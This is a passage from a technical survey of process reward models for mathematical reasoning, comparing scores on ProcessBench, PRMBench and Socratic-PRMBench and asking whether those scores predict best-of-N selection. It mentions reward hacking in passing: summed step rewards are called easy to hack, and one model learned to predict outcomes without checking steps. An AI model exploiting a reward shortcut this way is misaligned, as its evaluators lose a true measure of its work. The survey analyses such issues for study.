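At the end of 2024, the open PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested had average F1 scores between 26.6 and 42.1. They did worst on hard problems. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, for example, scored 70.8 on GSM8K but only 21.0 on Omni-MATH. The team's own PRM, trained on the human labels described in the first section, averaged 56.5. The best critics scored higher, with GPT-4o at 61.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview at 71.5, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini at 87.9. Zheng and colleagues attribute the critics' advantage to the reasoning they can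 write before reaching a verdict, which a standard PRM cannot do. They attribute the PRMs' weakness largely to Monte Carlo labels, which a later section covers in more detail.

Some of these scores depend heavily on how many responses each model gave. ProcessBench reports a majority vote over eight responses for each open model but a single response for GPT-4o and o1-mini. When QwQ-32B-Preview gave one response, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, its average fell from 71.5 to 49.1, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's fell by less than three points. A critic's ProcessBench score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of responses, which also determines how much compute the critic needs.

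### Training on final answers alone

To avoid paying for human step labels, several groups have tried to train PRMs using only whether the final answer is correct, but a wrong final answer does not show which step failed.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* starts from the rule that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. Its PRM estimates, after each step t, the probability pₜ that an error has already occurred. Training requires a single prediction for the whole solution, to compare with the final-answer label. The maximum of the pₜ seems the natural choice, but with it the PRM learned to judge only after the last step. By then it has seen the whole solution, so it can predict the label without locating the error. The developers therefore use a weighted average,

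P = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) ÷ Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

A small α brings P close to the maximum, and a large α brings it close to the plain mean. If the four error probabilities are 0.02, 0.04, 0.93 and 0.95, P is 0.93 for α = 0.2 and 0.68 for α = 1. Steps with a high error probability get the most weight, but every step gets some and so receives some training signal.

With a 7-billion-parameter base model, this PRM averages 40.2 on ProcessBench, 2.1 points above the next-best method in the comparison. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because the developers tried 20 values of α and kept the one that scored highest on ProcessBench's MATH subset. Without that subset, the lead shrinks to about one point, and the next-best method scores higher on both olympiad-level subsets.

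The developers acknowledge that flawed solutions with correct answers break their starting rule. In one experiment with PRM800K, they marked a solution as wrong if people had found a wrong step in it, but hid the position of that step from the PRM. With these cleaner labels and a suitable α, their method came close to a PRM trained on all the step labels. The performance loss in the main experiment may therefore come more from incorrect labels based on final answers than from not knowing where the error is.

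Results from Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, fit this explanation. They used final-answer labels from a dataset that a language-model judge had filtered, which leaves fewer cases where the answer and the reasoning disagree. Their 4-billion-parameter PRM scored 56.2 with these labels alone, 58.3 with a fifth of the human labels in PRM800K, and 65.8 with both. But their base model is newer than the one behind the 40.2, so cleaner labels are only one possible reason for the difference.

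*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports a much higher score, 85.2, for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 solutions with final-answer labels. The model writes out its reasoning before it labels the steps and the final answer. The training method, called TIPS, gives a reward of 1 if the model correctly predicts whether the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore never depends directly on the step labels.

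Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to the same input and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If three of eight responses predict the outcome correctly, each of the three gets 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 and each of the other five gets 0 − 3/8 = −0.375. The update applies this value to every token in the response, including the reasoning and the step labels. If responses that check the steps carefully are more often right about the outcome, training makes careful checking more common.

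The paper supports this idea with a lower bound:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

Here Z is the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D whether the final answer is correct, and R what the model has encoded about the input before it writes anything. Pₑ is the error rate of the outcome predictions. H measures uncertainty, and H_b is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The left side is the information the reasoning contains about step correctness. The bound is high when the outcome is hard to predict from R alone, the model still predicts it well, and the step labels almost determine it.

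Flawed solutions with correct answers weaken the last condition. Half of ProcessBench solutions reach a correct final answer, so before the steps are checked, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given solution does. Knowing only whether the solution contains an error reduces this to 0.37 bits in the MATH subset and 0.70 bits in Omni-MATH. TIPS trained a model on solutions to MATH problems, where reasoning and answer are more closely linked, and the model still scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH. The bound also applies only to the model's reasoning, so it does not guarantee that the step labels the model prints agree with that reasoning.

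Several of the paper's experiments suggest that the written reasoning matters. Training raised the smaller Qwen3 instruct model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by 0.7 points when it had to output labels without reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the same model's score on AIME 2026, a competition test, from 53.3% to 55.8%, but slightly lowered its ProcessBench score. TIPS left the AIME score unchanged, so its gain on ProcessBench does not come simply from better problem solving.

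The method can also fail. When the developers applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They suspect that this weaker model learned to judge the final answer without thoroughly checking the steps. A developer who monitors only outcome accuracy could miss such a decline.

### Training without any labels

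Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without step labels or reference answers. Their method inserts a plus sign after each step before a candidate error and a minus sign after the candidate. The language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct then assigns a probability to each sign, and the sum of the log probabilities measures how plausible that error position is. The method scores several solutions in one sequence, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The PRM, built on the same language model, learns to choose positions with high joint scores.

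The resulting PRM has F1 scores of 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, an average of 48.4. Scoring each solution separately with the untrained model gives an average of 37.2, so joint scoring and training add about 11 points. But this baseline does not write any reasoning, and when Zheng and colleagues prompted the same Qwen model as an ordinary critic, it averaged about 50 with a single response and 52.2 with a vote over eight. The unsupervised PRM is thus no better at finding errors than the model it came from, but, like any standard PRM, it takes less compute to run.

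### Where scores stood in late 2026

The table gives average F1 scores from 2024 to September 2026. "Critic" means that the model received a prompt and no special training for the task.

| Model | Labels used to train it as a scorer | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, critic | None | 87.9 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Final answers | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, critic | None | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, critic | None | 79.4 |
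| Claude-4.7-Opus, critic | None | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and model judgements | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and model judgements | 73.5 |
| Gan and colleagues, 4B | Human step labels and final answers | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, 14B | None | 48.4 |
| Nikulkov, 8B | Final answers | 44.9 |
| *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, 7B | Final answers | 40.2 |

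The models near the top write out reasoning before they judge. The TIPS model and the last two in the table all learned from final answers, yet the TIPS model scores at least 40 points higher than the other two. Much of the difference may come from the base model's ability to reason. Before TIPS training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model already scored 60.3 as a critic, more than the PRM trained on human labels.

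The table covers only some current models, so others may score higher, and its scores come from papers that used different prompts and numbers of responses. Although o1-mini, a model from 2024, has the lead, this doesn't show that critics have stopped improving, because developers may not have tested newer models with comparable amounts of reasoning. For a score near 85, chance in the selection of solutions alone gives a 95% margin of roughly one point either way, so GPT-5.4-Instruct, Claude-4.7-Opus and the 72-billion-parameter PRM are effectively tied.

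### Label quality and room at the top

Disagreement among annotators limits how much further scores can usefully rise. The agreement figures that Zheng and colleagues published imply that at least one annotator disagreed with the final label for about 46% of the flawed solutions and 12% of the correct ones. They also suggest that an average annotator would score an F1 of about 94 on GSM8K, 92 on MATH, 90 on OlympiadBench and 88 on Omni-MATH against those labels. These estimates favor the annotators because their own votes helped set the labels. On the same subsets, o1-mini scored 93.2, 88.9, 87.2 and 82.4, already within six points of an average annotator on each.

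Zheng and colleagues say that some labels are probably wrong, especially on olympiad-level problems. Once models score near 90, some of the answers counted as errors may therefore be correct. Further gains could then come from matching the annotators' habits, such as how much justification they expect, rather than from better mathematics.

The discarded solutions, by contrast, may make a model's score overstate how well it will do in practice. The 30% that were dropped, roughly 1,450 solutions, probably included many of the hardest to judge, and users cannot remove such cases from their own data. Dropping them was still reasonable, because a benchmark cannot score a model on solutions its experts disagree about.

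A model can find the first wrong step but explain the error incorrectly. The TIPS developers had two annotators with PhD-level training check 60 ProcessBench judgements by a weaker version of their model (average F1 77.7). The model located the first error in 47 cases, but its explanation was accurate in only 38 of these. Anyone who wants to show the explanation to a student or use it to repair a solution should expect a lower success rate than the F1 score suggests.

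### Overlap with training data

ProcessBench takes its problems from public datasets, and its labels have been public since 2024, so the training data of later models may include either. PRM800K poses a more specific risk because it shares problems with ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues removed the shared problems before training their own PRM, and anyone comparing PRMs trained on PRM800K should check whether the developers did the same.

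The training data for TIPS comes from the MATH training set, while ProcessBench uses problems from the test set. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes a check for overlap only for its separate experiments on tool-using agents. The lack of a reported check for the mathematics experiments is not evidence of leakage, and the model's strong scores on the olympiad-level subsets suggest that it learned more than familiar MATH problems. But the benchmark could have been in its base model's pretraining data, and checking the 3,200 training solutions would not reveal this. New problems with new solutions would be a stronger test.

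### Solutions that correct themselves

ProcessBench solutions are short, averaging between 5 and 9 steps, and at most about 9% in any group have 15 or more. The twelve models that wrote them all date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model that writes long traces, tries several approaches and returns to earlier mistakes. Errors in such long traces may look different from those in ProcessBench, and a PRM has many more chances to flag a correct step as wrong.

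Self-correction also makes the first-error rule less useful. Suppose a model working on the fraction problem writes "5x = 6x − 7", then corrects the 7 to 2 × 7 = 14 and continues with "5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14". Under the first-error rule, the label would mark the false equation, even though the model corrected it and the final derivation is valid. A PRM that lowers its score there and never raises it again would do well on ProcessBench but would wrongly reject the corrected solution in best-of-N.

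Gan and colleagues designed their PRM for such cases. For each step it estimates a break probability, that the step spoils a valid derivation, and a repair probability, that the step fixes a faulty one. If v is the probability that the derivation was valid before the step, its new value is

v′ = v(1 − break) + (1 − v) × repair.

For example, if v is 0.98 before the false equation, and that equation has a break probability of 0.95 and a repair probability of 0, the value falls to about 0.05. If the correction has a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.90, it raises the value to about 0.90. Without the repair term, the value could never rise.

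Removing the repair term lowers this PRM's ProcessBench score by only 1.3 points, from 65.8 to 64.5. A small drop is expected because ProcessBench tests only whether a model finds the first error and gives no credit for recognizing a later repair. Training data for the repair term are also scarce, since PRM800K's labels mostly stop at the first error. Developers who work with long reasoning traces therefore need a test that also labels the steps after an error. They need other benchmarks, such as Hard2Verify, which a later section covers, for problems where a correct final answer doesn't establish that the solution is right.

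## Testing which kinds of error a process reward model detects

ProcessBench measures how often a model finds the first wrong step, but its score does not distinguish between kinds of error. A PRM that catches arithmetic slips and misses unstated assumptions could score the same as one with the opposite strengths. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases. It contains 6,216 solutions, nearly all with a planted error of a known kind, and labels all 83,456 of their steps as correct or wrong.

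### How the faults get into the solutions

Song and colleagues started from error-free solutions in PRM800K. They gave GPT-4o each problem, its answer, its solution, and a description of one kind of fault. GPT-4o rewrote the solution to include the fault, sometimes changing the problem too, and listed the steps that were now wrong. These lists became the labels.

After a filter removed badly structured outputs, five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or similar qualifications checked 10% of the cases. They judged that more than 92% of the altered solutions looked plausible and were wrong in the intended way. If the sample is representative, up to 8% of the benchmark, or about 500 cases, may fail this standard. The volunteers judged each solution as a whole and did not relabel its steps, so the check provides little evidence about mistakes in the step labels.

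An average case has 13.4 steps, 2.1 of them wrong, and the first error comes at about step 8. Only about one of the five or six steps after it is labeled wrong, partly because GPT-4o could list only steps it had changed. A later step that it left alone counts as correct, even if it relies on a false result. A PRM that keeps its scores low after the first error loses points on such steps, although this behavior can be useful in best-of-N.

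### Nine categories in three groups

The simplicity group covers steps that a solution does not need, with one category for redundant steps and another for circular reasoning. In one problem, an ice cream costs 1,200 lire or $1.50, and the task is to convert 1,000,000 lire to dollars. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 and multiplies by 1,000,000 to get $1,250. GPT-4o added one step that repeats the division and another that repeats the multiplication. PRMBench labels both added steps as wrong, although they are true.

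Steps in the four soundness categories contain false statements. A step may contradict an established fact, contradict another step, apply a rule where it does not hold, or assert something false with great confidence. In another version of the lire problem, GPT-4o added a 10% transaction fee that was not in the problem, which raised the answer to $1,375. Song and colleagues define the last two categories as special cases of the first, so small differences between their scores mean little.

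The sensitivity group concerns details that are easy to overlook. In the first category, the solution leaves out a necessary condition. For example, GPT-4o changed the equation |x − 3| = 5, whose solutions are 8 and −2, to (√(x − 3))² = 5 but kept the old method. The new solution still includes −2, although the square root requires x to be at least 3. The second category contains statements that look right but have a subtle flaw. The third, multi-solution consistency, has 165 cases, all correct solutions to problems that can be solved in more than one way. They test whether a PRM accepts an unfamiliar method.

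### How PRMScore works

PRMBench's main metric, PRMScore, combines two F1 scores. Unlike the F1 in ProcessBench, each is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall. One treats correct steps as the target, and the other treats wrong steps as the target:

PRMScore = 0.5 × F1(correct) + 0.5 × F1(wrong).

*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that uses the same metric, states these weights. Song and colleagues' published scores are consistent with them.

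ReasonEval-7B, a PRM that labels nearly every step correct, shows how the metric behaves. Out of every 1,000 steps in PRMBench, about 843 are correct and 157 are wrong. ReasonEval-7B accepts 805 of the correct steps (95.5%) and mistakenly flags the other 38. It flags only 33 of the wrong steps (21.2%) and accepts the other 124.

For correct steps, precision is 805 ÷ 929, or 87%, and recall is 95.5%, so F1 is about 91. For wrong steps, precision is 33 ÷ 71, or about 47%, and recall is 21.2%, so F1 is about 29. The PRMScore is therefore about 60, although the model misses nearly four out of five wrong steps.

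A program that accepted every step would score about 46, with 91 for correct steps and 0 for wrong ones. Song and colleagues put random guessing at 50.0 and conclude that some models do worse than chance. However, a random guesser scores 50 if it flags 15.7% of steps, the true share of wrong ones. A coin flip, which flags half of the steps, scores about 43. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0, but it flagged 61.1% of the wrong steps and 48.5% of the correct ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart.

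### Which errors the models miss

Human volunteers scored 83.8. The best models, Gemini-2.0-Thinking and o1-mini, both scored 68.8 as critics, and the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2. DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.8 and GPT-4o scored 66.8.

The differences among these models are too small to rank them. To save money, Song and colleagues tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 cases. GPT-4o's score also ranged from 66.8 to 68.2 depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. The human score is also an estimate. Three volunteers each labelled 50 cases in three categories, so the score for each category depends on one person.

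The share of wrong steps that each model flags is more informative than the overall score.

| Planted fault | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | ReasonEval-7B | GPT-4o, critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 5.4% | 25.1% | 70.4% |
| Circular reasoning | 22.8% | 13.6% | 66.2% |
| Contradiction of a fact | 50.6% | 23.7% | 55.4% |
| Contradiction of another step | 54.5% | 29.4% | 74.3% |
| Rule applied where it does not hold | 58.7% | 23.8% | 80.4% |
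| Confident false claim | 64.1% | 29.0% | 56.5% |
| Missing condition | 24.1% | 15.4% | 34.7% |
| Subtly flawed statement | 44.3% | 16.9% | 39.3% |
| All wrong steps | 38.7% | 21.2% | 58.2% |
| Correct steps accepted | 93.8% | 95.5% | 82.9% |

All three models accept correct steps more reliably than they flag wrong ones. Song and colleagues call this a bias toward positive rewards. Part of it may come from the choice of threshold, which a developer can raise to catch more errors, though more correct steps will then be flagged too.

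All three models have trouble detecting missing conditions, but the group averages don't show this. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averages 77.0 on sensitivity, higher than its 73.9 on soundness. But the sensitivity average includes the category without errors, where accepting every step is correct and the model scores 99.4. Its average on the other two sensitivity categories is 65.8.

### Whether a redundant step is an error

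A redundant step can be valid, so a PRM trained to judge step correctness should accept it. Song and colleagues note that PRM800K's neutral label often marks redundant steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) reports that the PRM Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K counted neutral steps as correct, so it was trained to accept them. ReasonEval-7B, which had the best redundancy score of any PRM, was designed to rate redundancy separately from validity.

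Counting redundancy as an error also affects the ranking. When the redundancy category and the category without errors are excluded, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has an unweighted average of 69.4 across the other seven, compared with 68.5 for DeepSeek-R1, 68.4 for o1-mini and 68.1 for Gemini-2.0-Thinking. This moves the PRM from just behind the best critics to just ahead of them. The lead is small, but the change in order makes PRMBench's overall score weak evidence that critics judge correctness better than the best PRM does.

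A redundancy score is useful because unnecessary steps waste compute and make summed step rewards easy to hack. But giving repetition a low score can discourage useful checking. PRMBench labels a repeated multiplication as wrong in the lire problem. In a multi-solution case about the price of pencils, it marks several steps correct when they substitute the answer back into the original equations. The second check is more useful, but a PRM could easily learn to mark down both. It is safer to measure redundancy separately and decide how much weight to give it.

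GPT-4o has a high detection rate, but in the redundancy cases it also wrongly rejected about a third of the steps that were not redundant, accepting only 66.5% of them.

### Planted and natural errors

Some planted errors are easier to notice than a policy's own mistakes would be. One faulty step begins with a plan to "incorrectly substitute" one expression for another, which a critic can flag from the wording without doing any algebra. Other planted errors are subtler. One problem is to prove a false claim about vector functions, and the original solution refutes the claim with a counterexample. GPT-4o replaced this with a tidy proof that wrongly extends the mean value theorem from real-valued functions to vector functions, a mistake that a policy could plausibly make.

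The labels can be wrong too. One published case asks for the product of four terms, (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8), which equals 1/8. GPT-4o inserted a detour that uses the formula

sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2)

and marked eight steps as wrong. The formula is true, and the next two steps apply it correctly. The first false value appears only after that. PRMBench also labels as wrong a later step that gives the correct answer, although this step does not justify it. In the detour, Gemini-2.0-Thinking accepted the formula and lost credit for doing so.

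In this case, GPT-4o's judgments matched 15 of the 16 labels, while Gemini-2.0-Thinking's matched 10. One example is not enough to show that GPT-4o has an advantage in judging errors it inserted itself, but the possibility is a reason to treat its PRMBench score with caution. Label errors of this kind may also partly explain why the human score is below 100.

### Testing on a common training set

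PRMBench takes its original solutions from both the training and test sets of PRM800K, which many developers use to train PRMs. A PRM's training data may therefore include the same problem and solution, with every step labeled acceptable. The test version would then differ from the training version in only a few places.

A PRM that remembers the original solution might do better on PRMBench because it notices the altered steps, or worse because it learned that the solution was good and gives all of it high scores. Llemma-PRM800k-7B scored 52.0, only slightly more than the 50.5 and 50.3 of two related PRMs, so familiarity does not guarantee a high score. Pisano and Navigli left all models trained on PRM800K out of their PRMBench comparison, which is the safer choice.

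Developers do not always describe training data accurately or in full, which makes the overlap harder to check. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's performance partly to PRM800K, but Pisano and Navigli describe the model's training set as synthetic and unpublished, which fits Zhang and colleagues' own account.

### Sorting errors by the role of the step

Socratic-PRMBench, which does not use PRM800K, classifies errors by what a step is supposed to do. Its six reasoning patterns are transformation (restating the problem), decomposition (splitting it into parts), regathering (collecting relevant facts), deduction, verification and integration (combining results). Li and colleagues divide the errors in these patterns into 20 kinds. Faulty decomposition, for example, may leave out a necessary subproblem or add an irrelevant one.

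The benchmark's problems come from GSM8K, Omni-MATH, MathBench and OlympiadBench. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated the solutions after training on 19,000 examples that GPT-4o had rewritten so that each step followed a known pattern. GPT-4o then planted one kind of error in each solution that had a correct answer and in which it had found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether each altered solution looked plausible and contained the intended error. It accepted 92.7%, leaving 2,995 cases. Three volunteers checked a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini's verdicts 93.3% of the time.

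OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 75.7, and GPT-4o scored lowest of the five critics, at 70.8. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 68.0. It accepted 90.8% of correct steps but flagged only 42.9% of wrong ones. It averaged about 79 on integration errors, but 57 on decomposition errors and 60 on transformation errors. Li and colleagues suggest that training data contain too few examples of the rarer patterns.

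The position of the errors may also explain the difference. Transformation errors first occur at step 1.5 on average, and integration errors at step 7.2. Song and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd's PRM detect wrong steps more reliably when they come later in a solution, whatever their type. The metric also favours integration, because about half of the steps in transformation cases are wrong, compared with a quarter in integration cases. A program that accepted every step would score about 34 on transformation and 43 on integration. Isolating the effect of the pattern would require cases with errors at similar positions and in similar proportions.

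### How the three benchmarks rank the same models

The table compares scores on the two benchmarks with planted errors and on ProcessBench, where the errors are the policies' own.

| Model | PRMBench | Socratic-PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 68.0 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.0 | 64.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o, critic | 66.8 | 70.8 | 61.9 |
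| o1-mini, critic | 68.8 | not tested | 87.9 |

The first two PRMs are nearly tied on PRMBench but more than 30 points apart on ProcessBench. Likewise, o1-mini leads GPT-4o by 2 points on PRMBench and by 26 on ProcessBench. These differences suggest that success with planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. However, planting is probably not the main cause of the differences, because the two benchmarks with planted errors rank the Skywork and Math-Shepherd PRMs in opposite orders.

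Thresholds may explain some of this. On Socratic-PRMBench, Skywork-PRM-7B flagged 93.0% of wrong steps but accepted only 22.7% of correct ones. In PRMBench's main results, it flagged 42.7% of wrong steps and accepted 88.5% of correct ones. A separate comparison by Song and colleagues gives it a PRMScore of 36.2 instead of 65.1 and has it accepting 30.1% of correct steps. Such large differences would be surprising if the evaluators had all converted its scores into labels the same way. A fair comparison of planted and natural errors would use the same problems, thresholds and metric for both. Until such a comparison exists, someone choosing a PRM should test it on errors from their own policy.

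### Scores from 2026

Pisano and Navigli trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on about a million steps from planning problems, such as moving stacked blocks into a target arrangement. Planning software can determine whether each move is possible and whether it belongs to a shortest solution, so the labels require neither human judgement nor sampling. The model's PRMBench score rose from 65.5 to 67.5, close to that of the 72-billion-parameter version. F1 on wrong steps rose from 39.4 to 44.2, while F1 on correct steps fell from 91.5 to 90.9. Its ProcessBench score barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.6.

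Their PRMBench comparison gives Skywork-PRM-7B 81.7 for simplicity and 90.1 for sensitivity, far above every other PRM listed, but these scores are probably a copying error. They match the model's overall accuracy and a separate similarity measure in the original PRMBench results.

In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter PRMs on the same 80,000 solutions, with different step labels for each. Their method labels a step by how much it raises a language model's probability of the correct answer relative to incorrect ones. The resulting PRM scored 58.8 on PRMBench, or 60.7 when they also used Monte Carlo estimates for the early part of each solution. A PRM trained only on Monte Carlo labels scored 38.8.

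The size of that gap is doubtful. Lee and colleagues chose thresholds on the benchmark itself, so their scores are not comparable with those of models with fixed thresholds. The Monte Carlo PRM also scored below 46, the score it would have received for accepting every step. A threshold chosen to maximize PRMScore would have avoided this, so the comparison probably makes the Monte Carlo labels look worse than they are.

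## Whether benchmark scores predict gains in best-of-N selection

A developer who chooses a reward model by its score on RewardMATH, ProcessBench or PRMBench assumes that a higher-scoring model will also pick better answers in use. Testing this assumption takes the least compute in best-of-N selection, because it needs no training run and every reward model being compared can score the same batch of solutions.

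### How to run the check

The check needs one policy, one set of problems and one value of N. The policy generates N solutions to each problem, and every reward model scores the same solutions. A reward model's result is the share of problems on which the solution it scores highest has the correct final answer. The developer then compares the reward models' ranking on this measure with their ranking on the benchmark. Each PRM should combine its step scores using the rule that suits its labels.

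Majority voting on the same solutions is the baseline a reward model has to beat, and pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct, is the upper limit on its accuracy. In the best-of-8 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, voting reached 96.7% on GSM8K and pass@8 was 98.1%, a gap of 1.4 points. On OlympiadBench the figures were 44.4% and 59.6%, a gap of 15.2 points. Most reward models will therefore get similar scores in a test on easy problems.

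To compare the two rankings, take every pair of reward models. A pair is concordant if the model with the higher benchmark score also selects better, and discordant if it selects worse. Then

agreement = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs.

The result is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, a value of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are concordant, and tau equals Somers' D, the measure used in PRMBench's comparison.

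Unrelated rankings rarely give exactly zero. For n reward models without ties, chance alone produces a standard deviation of

√(2(2n + 5) ÷ (9n(n − 1))).

If benchmark scores and best-of-N gains were unrelated, Kendall's tau between them would have a standard deviation of 0.49 for four models, 0.32 for seven, 0.23 for eleven and 0.16 for twenty. With seven models, the two rankings must agree on at least 18 of the 21 pairs for the correlation to be significant at the usual two-sided 5% level. Most published comparisons of PRMs use about seven models, so they can detect only a very strong relationship.

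### Four PRMs with different labels

The three PRMs from the Qwen team mentioned in the first section ranked in opposite orders on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection. Zhang and colleagues trained a fourth PRM on the public Math-Shepherd data for the same comparison.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
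| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The fourth PRM comes last on both measures. With it included, three of the six pairs are concordant and three are discordant, so the agreement is zero.

The differences in selection are small enough to be largely noise. The PRM with the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels beats the one with human labels by an average of 1.0 point over seven test sets, but most of this lead comes from a 4.8-point gap on Minerva Math. On the other six sets the average gap is under 0.4 points, and on OlympiadBench the PRM with human labels is slightly ahead. In an earlier experiment, the same team trained two PRMs on the same Monte Carlo data, one with hard labels and one with soft labels. Both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, yet their best-of-8 results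 were 65.5% and 64.4%, a gap as large as the one between Monte Carlo and human labels.

Zhang and colleagues also scored solutions by multiplying their step scores for all four PRMs, a method that does not suit PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. If each PRM had used its best scoring method, the Monte Carlo PRM would probably have led the one trained on human labels by more.

ProcessBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy moved together when the team changed only one detail of a training recipe. Both fell as the team required more of the eight completions from a step to succeed before counting the step as correct. When the team kept only the solutions on which Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed, hard labels beat soft ones on both measures. So ProcessBench may be a better guide to variants of one PRM than to PRMs with different kinds of labels.

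### Whether tolerance of flawed solutions explains the reversal

Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the reversal other than noise. Best-of-N accuracy depends only on the final answer. A PRM that judges steps well gives a low score to a flawed solution with a correct answer, and may then select a solution whose answer is wrong. A PRM that misses the flaw selects the flawed solution and is scored as correct. Best-of-N would therefore favour PRMs that miss such flaws over PRMs that detect them.

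To test this, they took the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer and at least one error, and recorded how often each PRM found the first error. On this measure, the PRMs trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels, a judge's labels and human labels ranked in the opposite order from their best-of-8 results, as the explanation predicts.

A wider set of PRMs does not fit it as well. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data is by far the most tolerant, finding the first error in only 3.8% of these solutions on average across the four subsets, but it selects worse than the PRM with human labels, which finds 38.2%. The two PRMs that the Qwen team eventually released, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, are the strictest of all at 53.9% and 58.1%. They are also the best at selection, with 67.6% and 69.3%. (The averages are rough, because the GSM8K subset has only seven such solutions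 and counts for a quarter.)

A simple calculation shows why strictness costs so little. Nearly every solution with a wrong answer contains an error, so a PRM that judged steps perfectly would prefer any fully correct solution to all the others. It can lose a correct answer only if every solution that reaches that answer is flawed. Suppose two of eight solutions have the correct answer, and half of all such solutions are flawed, about the rate in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH subset. If the flaws are independent, both solutions are flawed a quarter of the time. The PRM then has eight flawed solutions to choose from and picks a correct answer with probability 2/8. Its overall accuracy on such problems is

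0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.81,

compared with 1 for a perfect judge of final answers. At the rate in the MATH subset, about 19%, its accuracy would be 97%. Flaws probably cluster on the same problems, which would make the loss larger. Still, tolerance can matter much only on hard problems where the policy seldom succeeds, and even there a strict PRM must first be accurate enough for strictness to be what holds it back.

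Zhang and colleagues also argue that developers who tune PRMs for best-of-N effectively turn them into ORMs. In four open PRMs, including Skywork-PRM-7B and the original Math-Shepherd PRM, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, and when step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, the lowest score largely determines a solution's rank. But at least some of these cases could come from a PRM working as intended. If a PRM estimates step value, its score for a failing solution should keep falling as the chance of recovery shrinks, and so be lowest at the end. These four PRMs also select no better than average, so if their developers did tune them for best-of-N, it brought little benefit.

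### Eleven PRMs and one outcome reward model

Zhang and colleagues published both scores for eleven PRMs in all, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy. The two scores rank 38 of the 55 pairs of PRMs the same way and 13 the opposite way, and the other 4 pairs are tied on best-of-8 accuracy. This gives an agreement of 0.45, nearly two standard deviations above zero, so the larger set suggests a positive relationship, whereas the four PRMs showed none.

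That relationship depends heavily on the two released Qwen PRMs, which rank first and second on both measures. Among the other nine models, 19 pairs are concordant, 13 discordant and 4 tied, so the agreement falls to 0.17, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Some of the nine are also closely related, such as the two stages of EurusPRM, so there are fewer than nine independent data points.

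The released PRMs may also have an advantage in this test that ProcessBench does not measure. The 7-billion-parameter version started from the same model that served as the policy, and its training solutions came from that model's family. It might do worse when selecting among solutions from another developer's model.

Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, is almost as good as a PRM of the same size at selecting answers but much worse at finding errors. To test it on ProcessBench, the team had it score successively longer beginnings of each solution. Its F1 was 38.9, about half the PRM's 78.3. In best-of-8 selection, the ORM reached 68.9% and the PRM 69.3%, and the ORM was ahead on four of the seven test sets. It also selected better than the 7-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. Someone who needs only final answers and has a good ORM would gain almost nothing from a PRM with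 twice its ProcessBench score.

### PRMBench's comparison with best-of-8

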